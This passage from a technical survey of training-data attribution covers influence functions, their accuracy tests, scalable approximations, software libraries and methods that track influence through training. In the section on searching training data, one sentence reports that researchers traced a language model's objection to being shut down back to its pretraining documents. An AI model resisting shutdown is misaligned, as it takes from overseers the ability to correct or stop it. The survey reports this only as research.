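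The formula is also additive, so the predicted effect of removing a group is the sum of the predictions for its members. In the worked example, the predicted effects are +0.25 for removing the 3 and −1.5 for removing the 10, which total −1.25. Removing both actually moves the estimate from 4 to 1.5, a change of −2.5. The prediction is half the actual change because half the data is gone. For a mean, the ratio of predicted to actual change depends only on how many values are removed, so the formula still ranks groups of equal size correctly.

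In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found something similar on real data. They trained simple classifiers, whose loss has a single minimum, on five datasets. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. They mostly chose groups of similar or highly influential examples, to make the approximation as inaccurate as they could. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was still between 0.89 and 0.99, although the predictions were often far too small.

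That agreement is not guaranteed. Koh and colleagues also constructed artificial data on which the formula gave the wrong sign for some groups' effects, compared with a more accurate estimate that recalculates the curvature after each removal. Near-duplicates are another obvious risk. The experiments did not establish whether the pattern holds for neural networks.

### Tests on neural networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that influence estimates can be unreliable even for single examples. They computed influence scores for networks of increasing size, removed individual training examples, continued training from the existing parameters and compared the results with the predictions.

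The first experiment used a network small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that makes the loss curve upwards more strongly, and 0.51 without it. In a separate test, widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Errors in inverting the Hessian can't explain these results.

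For larger image classifiers, the researchers took the 40 training images with the highest scores for a given test image. The table shows the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay on MNIST and CIFAR-10. "Hardest" is the test image with the highest loss and "typical" is one with the median loss.

| Network | MNIST, hardest | MNIST, typical | CIFAR-10, hardest | CIFAR-10, typical |
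|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (small) | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 (larger) | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-50 (deepest) | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The results varied a lot with the test image, and weight decay did not always help. For VGG13 on the hardest CIFAR-10 image, the correlation was higher without weight decay, at 0.73. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15.

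The ImageNet result is weak evidence against influence functions because the retraining it relied on was unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model a little longer without removing anything, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.68. A change that large can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph from 1.2 million. The smaller experiments are stronger evidence, although each correlation in the table comes from only one test image.

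### The proximal Bregman response function

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) accepted that influence functions poorly predict the results of retraining neural networks, but gave a different explanation. They argued that the formula, as researchers use it in practice, accurately estimates something other than the effect of retraining.

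To show this, they moved from real retraining to the computed score in five steps and measured how much each step changed the model's outputs on its training data. They did this for 20 randomly chosen removals per model. The table gives the average size of the change at each step for a small language model.

| Step | Change in outputs |
|---|---|
| Continue from the trained model instead of starting from scratch | 57.9 |
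| Add damping, which penalises moving far from the trained parameters | 30.8 |
| Take out the effect of training for longer | 61.7 |
| Replace the true response with a straight line | 5.0 |
| Compute the inverse Hessian's effect approximately | 3.3 |

The first three steps change what is being estimated, while the last two add error to the estimate. The first three also had much larger effects than the last two in the image classifiers the researchers tested.

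Their name for the quantity that remains after the first three steps is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. If $\theta^s$ stands for the parameters at the point where training stopped, the PBRF for removing $z$ is the set of parameters $\theta$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) \;-\; \frac{1}{n} L(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2.$$

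The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, a measure of distance built from the loss function. For half the squared error, it is half the squared difference between the new prediction and the old one. In effect, the model's own predictions replace the correct answers, so training on this term alone would not change the model. The second term rewards a higher loss on $z$, which pushes the model to unlearn that example. The last term, the damping, keeps the parameters close to their original values.

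Suppose training on 1, 2, 3 and 10 stopped early, at an estimate of 3. Finishing the training would raise the estimate to 4 with the value 10 and lower it to 2 without it, so the value 10 makes a difference of 2. Removing it and then finishing the training would change the early estimate by only −1, because the removal lowers the estimate by 2 but the extra training raises it by 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the PBRF gives a change of −1.4, and the damped influence function estimates this as $-7 / (4 \times 1.5) \approx -1.17$. With $\lambda = 2$, the PBRF's change would be only −0.64.

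In neural networks, the formula tracks the PBRF far better than it tracks retraining. For ResNet-20, an image classifier trained on a tenth of MNIST, Bae and colleagues found that the predicted changes in test loss had a rank correlation of −0.06 with retraining from scratch, 0.09 with continued training and 0.76 with the PBRF. For three other image classifiers, the correlation with the PBRF was between 0.52 and 0.99. These calculations replaced the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the model's outputs as linear in its parameters and has no negative curvature for common losses. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the damped formula with this matrix is exactly the PBRF's rate of change for a tiny change in an example's weight, so error arises only when one extrapolates that rate to full removal.

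The two groups also disagree about what makes the approximation fail. Basu and colleagues said that the straight-line approximation is worse in wide, deep networks. Bae and colleagues found that its error fell as networks became wider and was not strongly related to depth. The error rose sharply when they removed large groups of examples, so using the PBRF does not make it safe to assume that examples' effects add up.

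The PBRF describes how an existing model would change if it unlearned an example while staying much the same in other ways. A model trained without the example from the start could be quite different, for instance if the example steered early training towards one solution over another. A calculation that stays close to the finished model can't detect this. The PBRF also depends on $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses. It is a lenient standard for judging the formula, since Bae and colleagues constructed it to match what the formula computes.

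For some purposes the loss may not matter. Bae and colleagues gave a tenth of their MNIST training images random labels, and both the PBRF and influence functions helped them find the mislabelled ones. They also found that the formula agrees better with a form of retraining in which they continue training twice, once with the example and once without, and subtract one result from the other. On four small datasets, using the ordinary Hessian, this raised the rank correlation from between −0.14 and 0.57 to between 0.52 and 0.75. Much of the apparent failure therefore came from comparing the scores with models that had trained for longer.

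In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They approximated the Hessian with a method called EK-FAC and used the PBRF as their standard. They expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations inside a model during training, and they did not test how well the PBRF reflects the training effects they wanted to understand. Methods that follow the whole training run, such as Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC, go back to estimating what training without the example would have produced.

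## Making influence functions work on large language models

Applying the influence formula directly to a language model would take too much compute. It requires inverting the Hessian, which has a row and a column for every parameter, and computing a gradient for every training document that might have had an effect.

For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has $10^9 \times 10^9 = 10^{18}$ entries. At two bytes each, they would fill two million one-terabyte disks. Inverting the matrix by standard methods would take on the order of $10^{27}$ operations, or about 30,000 years on a processor that performs $10^{15}$ a second. One document's gradient has a billion entries and takes up 2 gigabytes, so storing the gradients of 100 million documents would require 200 million gigabytes. Grosse and colleagues point out that computing gradients for a whole pretraining corpus takes as much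 computation as pretraining, and that a simple search would repeat this for every output a researcher wanted to explain.

Researchers use the word "query" for the output they want to explain. They need only the product of the inverse Hessian and the query's gradient, not the whole inverse Hessian. They compute this product once per query, then take its dot product with each training example's gradient by multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

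Koh and Liang computed the product without building the Hessian, using an iterative method called LiSSA. To divide a gradient of 1 by a curvature of 0.5 in a single direction, LiSSA starts at 1, then repeatedly multiplies by $1 - 0.5$ and adds 1. The values go 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards the answer, 2. With a curvature of 0.001, getting within 1% of the answer takes about 4,600 steps. In a neural network, each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and every new query needs its own run.

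### Approximating the Hessian

Gradient similarity, the approximation that needs the least compute, replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix. The score is the dot product of the query's gradient and the training example's gradient, or the cosine of the angle between them. This treats directions in which the loss curves sharply the same as directions in which it is nearly flat.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the first with a curvature of 10 and the second with a curvature of 0.1, and the query's gradient is $(1, 1)$. Training example A has the gradient $(3, 0)$ and B has $(0, 1)$. Gradient similarity is 3 for A and 1 for B. Dividing each parameter's term by its curvature gives 0.3 for A and 10 for B, which reverses the ranking. When Grosse and colleagues applied gradient similarity to an 810-million-parameter language model, the top-ranked training sequences had no noticeable relationship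 to the query.

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) approximates the curvature in a form small enough to invert. It treats each layer separately, which drops all interactions between parameters in different layers. Separating the layers is not enough, because a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, so its block of the Hessian has 256 trillion entries.

K-FAC shrinks the block by using the structure of a layer's gradient. For one token, the gradient for the weight that links input $i$ to output $j$ is $a_i g_j$, where $a_i$ is the value of the input and $g_j$ is the gradient with respect to the output. The Gauss-Newton Hessian, which stands in for the true one, consists of averages of products of two such gradients. K-FAC replaces the average of each product with a product of averages:

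$$\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top \otimes gg^\top\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[gg^\top\big] = A \otimes S.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. In the example, $A$ and $S$ have only 16 million entries each, and inverting them separately gives the inverse of the whole block. If the query's gradient for the layer is arranged as a matrix $V$, its product with this inverse is $S^{-1} V A^{-1}$.

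The replacement is exact only if the sizes of the inputs are unrelated to the sizes of the output gradients. Take a layer with one input and one output, and two tokens. The first token has input $a = 1$ and output gradient $g = 3$, and the second has $a = 3$ and $g = 1$. The weight's gradient, $ag$, is 3 for both tokens, so its average square is 9. K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$ by the average of $g^2$, both 5, and gets 25.

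EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, reduces this error. It keeps the eigenvectors of K-FAC's matrix but measures the real average squared gradient along each one. In the example, this gives the correct 9. In a real layer, EK-FAC still ignores correlations between these directions. It also needs three times as much memory as the weights for a layer with equal numbers of inputs and outputs, and 5.25 times as much if one number is four times the other. To save memory, Grosse and colleagues split the matrices into smaller blocks for their largest models. They also applied EK-FAC only to the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a language model's parameters.

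On small networks and the 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC's scores matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA's did and better than gradient similarity did. EK-FAC was also orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA when computing scores for several queries.

In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) timed the methods on a tiny language model with about 1.6 million parameters in the layers they analysed. They scored 500 training examples for each of ten queries, then compared the rankings with those from conjugate gradient, another iterative way to solve the same formula.

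| Method | Rank correlation | Preparation | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.612 | 1.2 hours | 3.6 seconds |
| LiSSA | 0.518 | none | 1.25 hours |
| Gradient similarity | 0.219 | none | 5.8 seconds |

These correlations show how well each method computes the influence formula. They don't show how well the formula predicts retraining.

It is unclear how much the eigenvalue correction matters in practice. In Heo and colleagues' retraining tests on GPT-2, EK-FAC did better than K-FAC and the other uncompressed methods they tried. Sindlinger and colleagues, who worked with compressed gradients, saw no clear benefit from the correction and used plain K-FAC, which saves a pass through the training data.

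### Searching the training data

With EK-FAC, the query's side of the calculation takes little compute, but EK-FAC doesn't reduce the compute needed for the training gradients. Prefiltering can reduce the number of gradients needed by using a quick text search to select candidates and running the influence calculation only on those. Grosse and colleagues used a variant of BM25, a search formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. They kept the top 10,000 sequences for each query.

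A filter like this can't find influential documents that share no words with the query. When Grosse and colleagues searched without a filter for the sources of a model's objection to being shut down, they found a story about a man stranded in a desert, which has few words in common with the objection. Filtering also makes queries hard to compare, because a difference between their influential documents may come from the model or from the word search. Bao and colleagues filtered by meaning instead, using a separate model to turn each document into a list of numbers and keeping the documents whose numbers were closest to the query's. This can catch paraphrases, but it still misses documents whose influence has nothing to do with similar meaning.

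Query batching makes the filter unnecessary. A training example's gradient doesn't depend on the query, so one pass through the data can serve many queries. The researcher keeps all the processed query gradients in memory, computes each training gradient once, takes its dot product with every query gradient, and then discards the training gradient.

The query gradients are hard to fit into memory. Grosse and colleagues approximated each layer's query gradient with a rank-32 matrix, the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. For the layer with 4,000 inputs and outputs, these two smaller matrices contain 256,000 numbers in total, instead of 16 million. On their 52-billion-parameter model, the compression barely changed the scores and let them process hundreds of queries together.

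Even so, they had enough compute to search only part of the pretraining data. They used the distribution of scores to estimate how many unfiltered sequences they would need to scan to find ten as influential as the filter's top ten. For most queries the estimate was about 5 million, and they scanned at least 10 million.

### Storing compressed gradients

Query batching requires researchers to know all their queries in advance, but they usually think of new ones after seeing the first answers. They would therefore like to compute the training gradients once and reuse them. However, Grosse and colleagues found that loading the full gradients from disk is slower than recomputing them. Most work since then has focused on making the gradients smaller.

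TRAK, a 2023 method whose developers also introduced the LDS, uses random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a fixed matrix of random numbers to produce a much shorter list. Dot products between the short lists approximate those between the full gradients. With 1,024 numbers per list, the typical error is about 3% of the product of the two gradients' magnitudes, which is enough to hide a weak similarity. TRAK also replaces the network with a linearised model, whose output changes linearly as the parameters move away from their trained values. Fitting this model is a standard regression problem with the short lists as inputs, so the matrix to invert has only as many rows as each list has entries. The linearised model ignores any nonlinearity in the network's response, which adds to the projection error.

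In Bao and colleagues' test, TRAK took 18.6 hours to prepare, and its results had a correlation of only 0.013 with those from conjugate gradient. The low correlation is weak evidence about how well TRAK predicts the effects of retraining, because TRAK combines several models trained on random subsets of the data, while the reference ranking came from applying the influence formula to one model.

Projecting the full gradient of a large layer itself takes a lot of memory and computation. Reducing the 16 million entries in the example to 4,096 requires a random matrix with about 65 billion entries. LoGra, short for low-rank gradient projection, produces the same number of outputs by projecting the two factors of the gradient separately. One small matrix reduces the 4,000 inputs to 64 numbers, and another does the same for the output gradients. Together these matrices have 512,000 entries. LoGra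 combines their outputs into a 64-by-64 gradient without computing the full one, then estimates the curvature in this smaller space. Any part of the gradient outside the chosen directions is lost, whether the researcher picks the directions at random or from the data.

*LoRIF* (2026) compresses further by storing each projected gradient as a low-rank product. At rank 1, a 64-by-64 gradient takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096. LoRIF used 2.3 to 20 times less storage than LoGra at comparable quality. The paper also applies it to a 70-billion-parameter model.

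*Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) proposes using only the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into predictions, arguing that the useful gradient signal is concentrated there. Grosse and colleagues had found that influence was spread about evenly across layers on average, with the more abstract connections in the middle layers. A method that uses only the output layer could miss those connections.

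TrackStar is the method behind *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). It processes each gradient in four steps.

1. It divides each entry by that entry's typical size during training, which the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters, has already recorded.
2. It shortens the result by random projection.
3. It corrects for curvature with a matrix of average products of the shortened gradients. This matrix mixes training examples with queries from the task under study, so features that all the queries share, such as a common question format, count for less.
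4. It scales the result to length 1, so that the score for a query and a training example is the cosine of the angle between their processed gradients.

The last step stops a few examples with huge gradients from dominating every ranking, but it also discards the size of the effect. A document the model had already learned and one it predicted poorly get the same score if their processed gradients point in the same direction, so TrackStar scores can rank documents but can't predict how much the loss would change.

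TrackStar searched all the pretraining data of a model with 8 billion parameters, without prefiltering. The data contained 160 billion tokens in 365 million web passages and documents. The computation TrackStar needs grows only in proportion to the size of the model and of the dataset.

In September 2026, Heo and colleagues cut storage much further with eigenbasis-corrected one-bit gradient projection. For each layer, the method

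1. expresses the gradient in EK-FAC's directions, keeps the 262,144 with the largest curvature, and divides each entry by the square root of its damped curvature;
2. uses the gradients of 10,000 training examples to find the 2,048 combinations of these entries that capture the most information; and
3. stores only the sign of each of the 2,048 numbers, together with their average size.

The query's gradient goes through the first two steps but keeps its exact values. Suppose a training example's numbers are 3, −1, 2 and −2, and the query's are 2, 1, 1 and −1. The true dot product is 9. The average size of the training numbers is 2, so the stored version is 2, −2, 2 and −2, and the estimate is 6. Over thousands of numbers, such errors partly cancel. One bit takes a sixteenth the space of a 16-bit number, so the same disk can hold far more directions.

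On GPT-2, the method achieved a higher LDS with 96 kilobytes per example than LoGra, LoRIF and another compression method did with 1,536. With 384 kilobytes, its LDS was close to that of uncompressed K-FAC, which uses 162 megabytes. The table shows the storage per example for four OLMo 2 models.

| Model size | Full gradient | One-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 2.1 GB | 29 KB |
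| 7 billion | 13.0 GB | 58 KB |
| 13 billion | 25.4 GB | 72 KB |
| 32 billion | 62.4 GB | 116 KB |

The figures leave out the matrices that all examples share. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the matrices for the second step alone take up 481 gigabytes. That is small compared with a store for 100 million examples, but about 40 times the size of a store for 100,000 fine-tuning examples.

Even with compression, each gradient must also be computed once. For the 7-billion-parameter model, building the store took about 0.10 seconds per example on one processor, compared with 0.13 for LoGra. The store for a collection as large as TrackStar's would fit in about 21 terabytes, but building it would take a single processor more than a year. A thousand processors could build it in about ten hours.

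### Tracing a fine-tuned model back to its pretraining data

Grosse and colleagues studied pretrained models, although the conversations that interested them came from a fine-tuned assistant. Their scores therefore show how the pretrained model became able to give a response, but not why the fine-tuned assistant gave that response rather than another.

Applying the ordinary formula to the fine-tuned model treats its final parameters as if pretraining had produced them. If fine-tuning replaced the output layer to make, say, a yes-or-no classifier, the calculation is impossible because the model no longer predicts tokens and has no pretraining loss to differentiate.

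Bao and colleagues link the two stages by assuming that fine-tuning keeps the parameters close to their pretrained values. They model it as minimising the fine-tuning loss plus a penalty,

$$L_{\text{ft}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta_{\text{pt}}\|^2,$$

where $\theta_{\text{pt}}$ stands for the pretrained parameters. The influence of a pretraining document $z$ on a measurement $m$ of the fine-tuned model is then, up to a constant factor,

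$$\nabla m(\theta_{\text{ft}})^\top \,(H_{\text{ft}} + \alpha I)^{-1}\, H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta_{\text{pt}}).$$

The last two factors are the ordinary estimate of how the document moves the pretrained parameters, and the fine-tuning Hessian determines how much of that movement remains after fine-tuning. With one parameter, a fine-tuning curvature of 3 and $\alpha = 1$, moving the pretrained value by 1 moves the fine-tuned value by $1/(3+1) = 0.25$. If the fine-tuning curvature were 0, all of the movement would remain. Pretraining data therefore matter most in directions where the fine-tuning loss has little curvature.

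In practice they approximate both Hessians with EK-FAC. To check the assumption that the fine-tuned and pretrained models are close, they compared two fine-tuned models with their pretrained versions and found that the parameters had moved by no more than 8% of their original length. This supports the assumption, but it doesn't show that real fine-tuning, which has no such penalty, passes on changes in the way the formula describes.

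The two-stage formula beat the ordinary one on a fact-tracing test with a 560-million-parameter model when damping was low. With heavy damping the two gave similar results, because damping outweighs the differences in curvature and reduces both formulas to gradient similarity.

### Software libraries and comparisons on the same test

Researchers no longer have to write these methods themselves. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open library from the research group EleutherAI that includes EK-FAC, TRAK and the first public implementation of TrackStar. The library can store compressed gradients on disk or score documents as they stream in. On a machine with eight A100 processors, it handled models of up to 72 billion parameters with gradient similarity but only 14 billion with EK-FAC, because the curvature also takes up memory.

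Bergson can also explain behaviour that has no obvious loss, such as giving harmful advice. The user generates several answers to a prompt and has another model score them. The library then weights each answer's gradient by how far its score is from the group's average, and uses the result as the query.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, describe a newer library that captures gradients from an existing training program without changes to its code. Some of its speed comes from computing dot products directly from the factors $a$ and $g$. For a layer, the dot product of the gradients of examples $i$ and $j$ is

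$$\sum_{t}\sum_{s} \big(a^{(i)}_t \cdot a^{(j)}_s\big)\big(g^{(i)}_t \cdot g^{(j)}_s\big),$$

where $t$ and $s$ run over the tokens of the two examples. This avoids building the full gradients but compares every pair of tokens, so it suits short texts. The library estimates the cost of both routes for each layer and takes the cheaper one.

Liu and colleagues report that their library was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest rival. They also ran gradient similarity, K-FAC and EK-FAC on a 110-billion-parameter model with four H200 processors. Part of the speed advantage comes from compression that some rivals lack. With full gradients on a 410-million-parameter model, their K-FAC and EK-FAC ran 1.2 to 2.1 times as fast as Bergson's, and the two libraries were about equally fast at gradient similarity when scoring a single query.

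They also compared accuracy by training three models on 512 short passages, repeating each run 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time, and recording the change in loss on 64 test passages. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes and, in brackets, the time to score all 64 test passages on one processor. In the projected version, each layer's gradient is 64 by 64.

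| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | Olmo 3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, full | 0.66 (17 s) | 0.43 (447 s) | 0.40 (3,444 s) |
| EK-FAC, projected | 0.70 (15 s) | 0.42 (50 s) | 0.30 (126 s) |
| TrackStar | 0.52 (34 s) | 0.33 (289 s) | 0.37 (368 s) |

Projection reduced accuracy little or not at all on the two smaller models. On the largest, it cut the time from nearly an hour to about two minutes, but the correlation fell by a quarter. With only 50 passages removed per model, differences of a few hundredths mean little. Each training run also had only 16 updates, so the results are weak evidence about pretraining.

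Quirke and colleagues measured the LDS for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, using 50 queries and 400 retrained models. EK-FAC scored 0.26 and TrackStar, which compressed the gradients, scored 0.18. These figures cannot be compared with the correlations in the table, which come from removing one passage at a time. On the same LDS test, Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC, which follows the whole training run instead of starting from the finished model, scored 0.98.

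## Tracking influence through the whole training run

An influence function starts from the finished model, so it doesn't account for when training used each example or what the model learned afterwards. Both can change an example's effect. Suppose a model with one parameter, $\theta$, starts at 0 and trains on the numbers 8, 2 and 6, one at a time. Each step moves $\theta$ halfway to the current number, so it goes to 4, then 3, then 4.5. The 8 moved $\theta$ by 4, but the two later steps each halved that movement, so skipping the 8 would lower the final value by only 1. If the model trained on the numbers in reverse order, it would end at 5.25, and skipping the 8 would lower this by 2.75.

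### Adding up the steps that used an example

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which credits a training example with the fall in test loss during each step that uses it. In the toy run, the right answer to the test question is 5 and the loss is half the squared error.

| Example | Test loss before its step | Test loss after its step | TracIn credit | Change in final loss from skipping the step |
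|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 12 | +1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 | −0.125 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.125 | 1.875 | +1.875 |

The credits add up to 12.375, which is the whole fall in test loss over the run. The 8 gets nearly all of the credit, although without it the later steps would have produced most of that reduction. TracIn therefore attributes the fall in loss during training to individual examples, but doesn't estimate what would happen if an example were missing. Garima and colleagues see this as an advantage when the data contain near-copies, because each copy still gets credit for its own steps.

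Computing the exact credits requires measuring the test loss at every step, so the researchers approximated them. In a small step, the fall in test loss is roughly the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, times the dot product of the training and test gradients. The practical version evaluates these products only at saved checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ from different points in training:

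$$\text{TracInCP}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(z, \theta_i) \cdot \nabla L(z', \theta_i).$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the learning rate around checkpoint $i$. The score is gradient similarity summed over several stages of training. On a small MNIST network, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than scores from the last checkpoint, because gradients become small once the loss flattens out. In a CIFAR-10 test with 10% of the labels deliberately wrong, the 20% of images with the highest influence on their own loss included over 80% of the mislabelled images. The top 20% ranked by influence functions included less than half, although the researchers applied both methods only to the network's last layer.

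Garima and colleagues saw no obvious way to divide the exact change in loss among the examples in a batch. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) divides it with the Shapley value. Suppose $\theta$ is 0, the right answer is 5, and a batch contains two examples, A and B. A alone would move $\theta$ to 3 and lower the test loss by 10.5, and B alone would move it to 4 and lower the loss by 12. Together they overshoot to 7 and lower the loss by 10.5. Averaging the change each example makes over the two orders in which they could be added gives A a value of 4.5 and B a value of 6. In-Run Data Shapley adds up these values over all the steps of a single run, so the totals for all examples sum to the whole fall in loss.

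This avoids retraining, but *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that the developer needs the test data before training starts. The original method also applies only to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest way of updating parameters. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) extends it to Adam, a more complex optimiser. Like TracIn, In-Run Data Shapley starts each step from the parameters the real run had reached, so it leaves out how later steps would have compensated for a missing example.

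### Following an example's effect to the end

To predict the result of removing an example, one has to carry its effect through every later step. Researchers call this unrolling. If training with SGD uses example $z$ at step $k$ in a batch of one, the estimated change in the measured behaviour $\phi$ from skipping it is

$$\eta_k\, \nabla \phi(\theta_T)^\top \Big[\prod_{t=k+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t)\Big] \nabla L(z, \theta_k),$$

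where $T$ is the number of steps and $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss at step $t$. Each factor in the product shows how much of an earlier change in the parameters one later step preserves. In the toy run, the learning rate is 0.5 and the curvature is 1, so each factor is 0.5.

Unrolling works for models that have not finished training, but it needs the parameters at every step. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one copy takes up 14 gigabytes, so storing a copy for each of 100,000 steps would take 1.4 million gigabytes.

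Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, reduced this to six checkpoints with a method called SOURCE. It divides the run into segments and treats the gradients and curvature as steady within each one. The simplest case has a single direction with curvature $h$, and an example whose gradient in that direction stays at $g$ for $K$ steps. Each step adds a push of $\eta g$, and later steps shrink it. Adding up what remains gives

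$$g \cdot \frac{1 - (1 - \eta h)^K}{h}.$$

For a long segment, this approaches $g/h$, the ordinary influence estimate. After 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.01, a direction with curvature 2 gives $0.43g$, close to the ordinary estimate of $0.5g$. A direction with curvature 0.001 gives about $g$, while the ordinary formula gives $1{,}000g$. Like damping, limited training time prevents huge movements in flat directions, but the size of the correction comes from the training run rather than the researcher's choice.

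Segments also let SOURCE handle training in several stages, while the ordinary formula can't separate the stages. In tests on image, text and regression models, SOURCE predicted the effects of removing groups of examples better than earlier methods. Its advantage was clearest for models that had not finished training or had trained in several stages.

### Differentiating exactly through training

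MAGIC, the method from Ilyas and Engstrom, drops the approximations and calculates the exact derivative of the measured behaviour with respect to every training example's weight. Let $s_t$ be the state of training before step $t$, which includes the parameters and any running averages that the optimiser keeps, and let $h_t$ now stand for the update that produces $s_{t+1}$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_w f(w) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\partial f(w)}{\partial s_{t+1}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial w}.$$

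The factor $\partial h_t / \partial w$ describes how the example weights directly change the state at step $t$. The factor $\partial f / \partial s_{t+1}$ describes how that change affects the final measurement after the remaining steps.

If the measurement in the toy run is the final prediction, the steps for 8, 2 and 6 have direct effects of 4, −1 and 1.5. Multiplying these by the shares that survive (0.25, 0.5 and 1) gives influences of 1, −0.5 and 1.5, which match the results of skipping each number separately. The estimate for a group is still the sum of its members' influences, and it can be wrong. Skipping both the 2 and the 6 lowers the final prediction by 0.5, but the estimated drop is 1.

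The calculation runs backwards from the last training step to the first. An algorithm called REPLAY stores only a few checkpoints and reruns parts of training to recover the states between them. *GUILD* (2026) uses this approach to measure how each demonstration affects a control policy that learns by imitation.

MAGIC needs fixed starting values and a fixed batch order, because the derivative describes one particular sequence of steps. It also needs smooth training, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight should roughly double the effect. Otherwise, even an exact derivative is a poor guide to what removing the example would do. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could often fix this by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but the method then can't measure the influence of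 data from those early steps.

Under these conditions, MAGIC's predictions were very accurate. The researchers removed different random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10, retrained an image classifier on the rest, and compared the predicted and actual test losses. The rank correlation was 0.96 for MAGIC and about 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on instructions and answers, MAGIC's correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss, whereas scores from TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude. MAGIC's accuracy fell when the researchers removed as much as 20% of the data, as expected of a linear prediction.

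Part of the gap may arise because the retrained models all shared one random seed, while TRAK estimates the average result of training across seeds. A developer who wants that average from MAGIC would have to repeat the calculation for several seeds and average the predictions.

The main obstacle is that each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, a query took about 15 minutes on one processor. TRAK and EK-FAC were far slower for a single query, but their running time barely grows with more queries, while MAGIC's grows in proportion. At three to five times the training computation, explaining one answer from the largest Olmo 3 model would take 168 to 280 days on the cluster that trained it in 56.

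### Sharing the cost between queries

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues reduced the number of backward passes by combining queries in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (September 2026). A backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of several queries' gradients returns the same weighted sum of their influence scores. Suppose one query's scores for two training examples are 3 and 1, and another's are 6 and 2. A pass on the sum of their gradients returns 9 and 3. The first query's scores are one third of these values, and the second's are two thirds. An additional forward pass through training supplies these fractions. Real queries' scores are rarely exact multiples of each other, so with fewer passes than queries the method can recover only part of each query's scores.

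The researchers developed two ways to choose the combinations. MAGE is designed to recover all the scores with the smallest total error, which favours queries with large scores. SPELL gives every query equal weight, which suits the rank-based LDS. The table shows the LDS for 500 queries after removing 1% of the data.

| Method | Backward passes | Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 92-million-parameter language model |
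|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | 100 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL kept about half of MAGIC's score with a fifth of the backward passes. This is useful for someone with hundreds of queries and a limited budget, but the loss of accuracy is large. SPELL also needs extra forward passes, so it saves less computation than the count of backward passes suggests.

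### Where the errors come from

Deng, Hu and colleagues measured the errors of the unrolling formula in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (May 2026). They removed an example from one training step, continued the run as before, and compared the change in test loss with the change the formula predicted.

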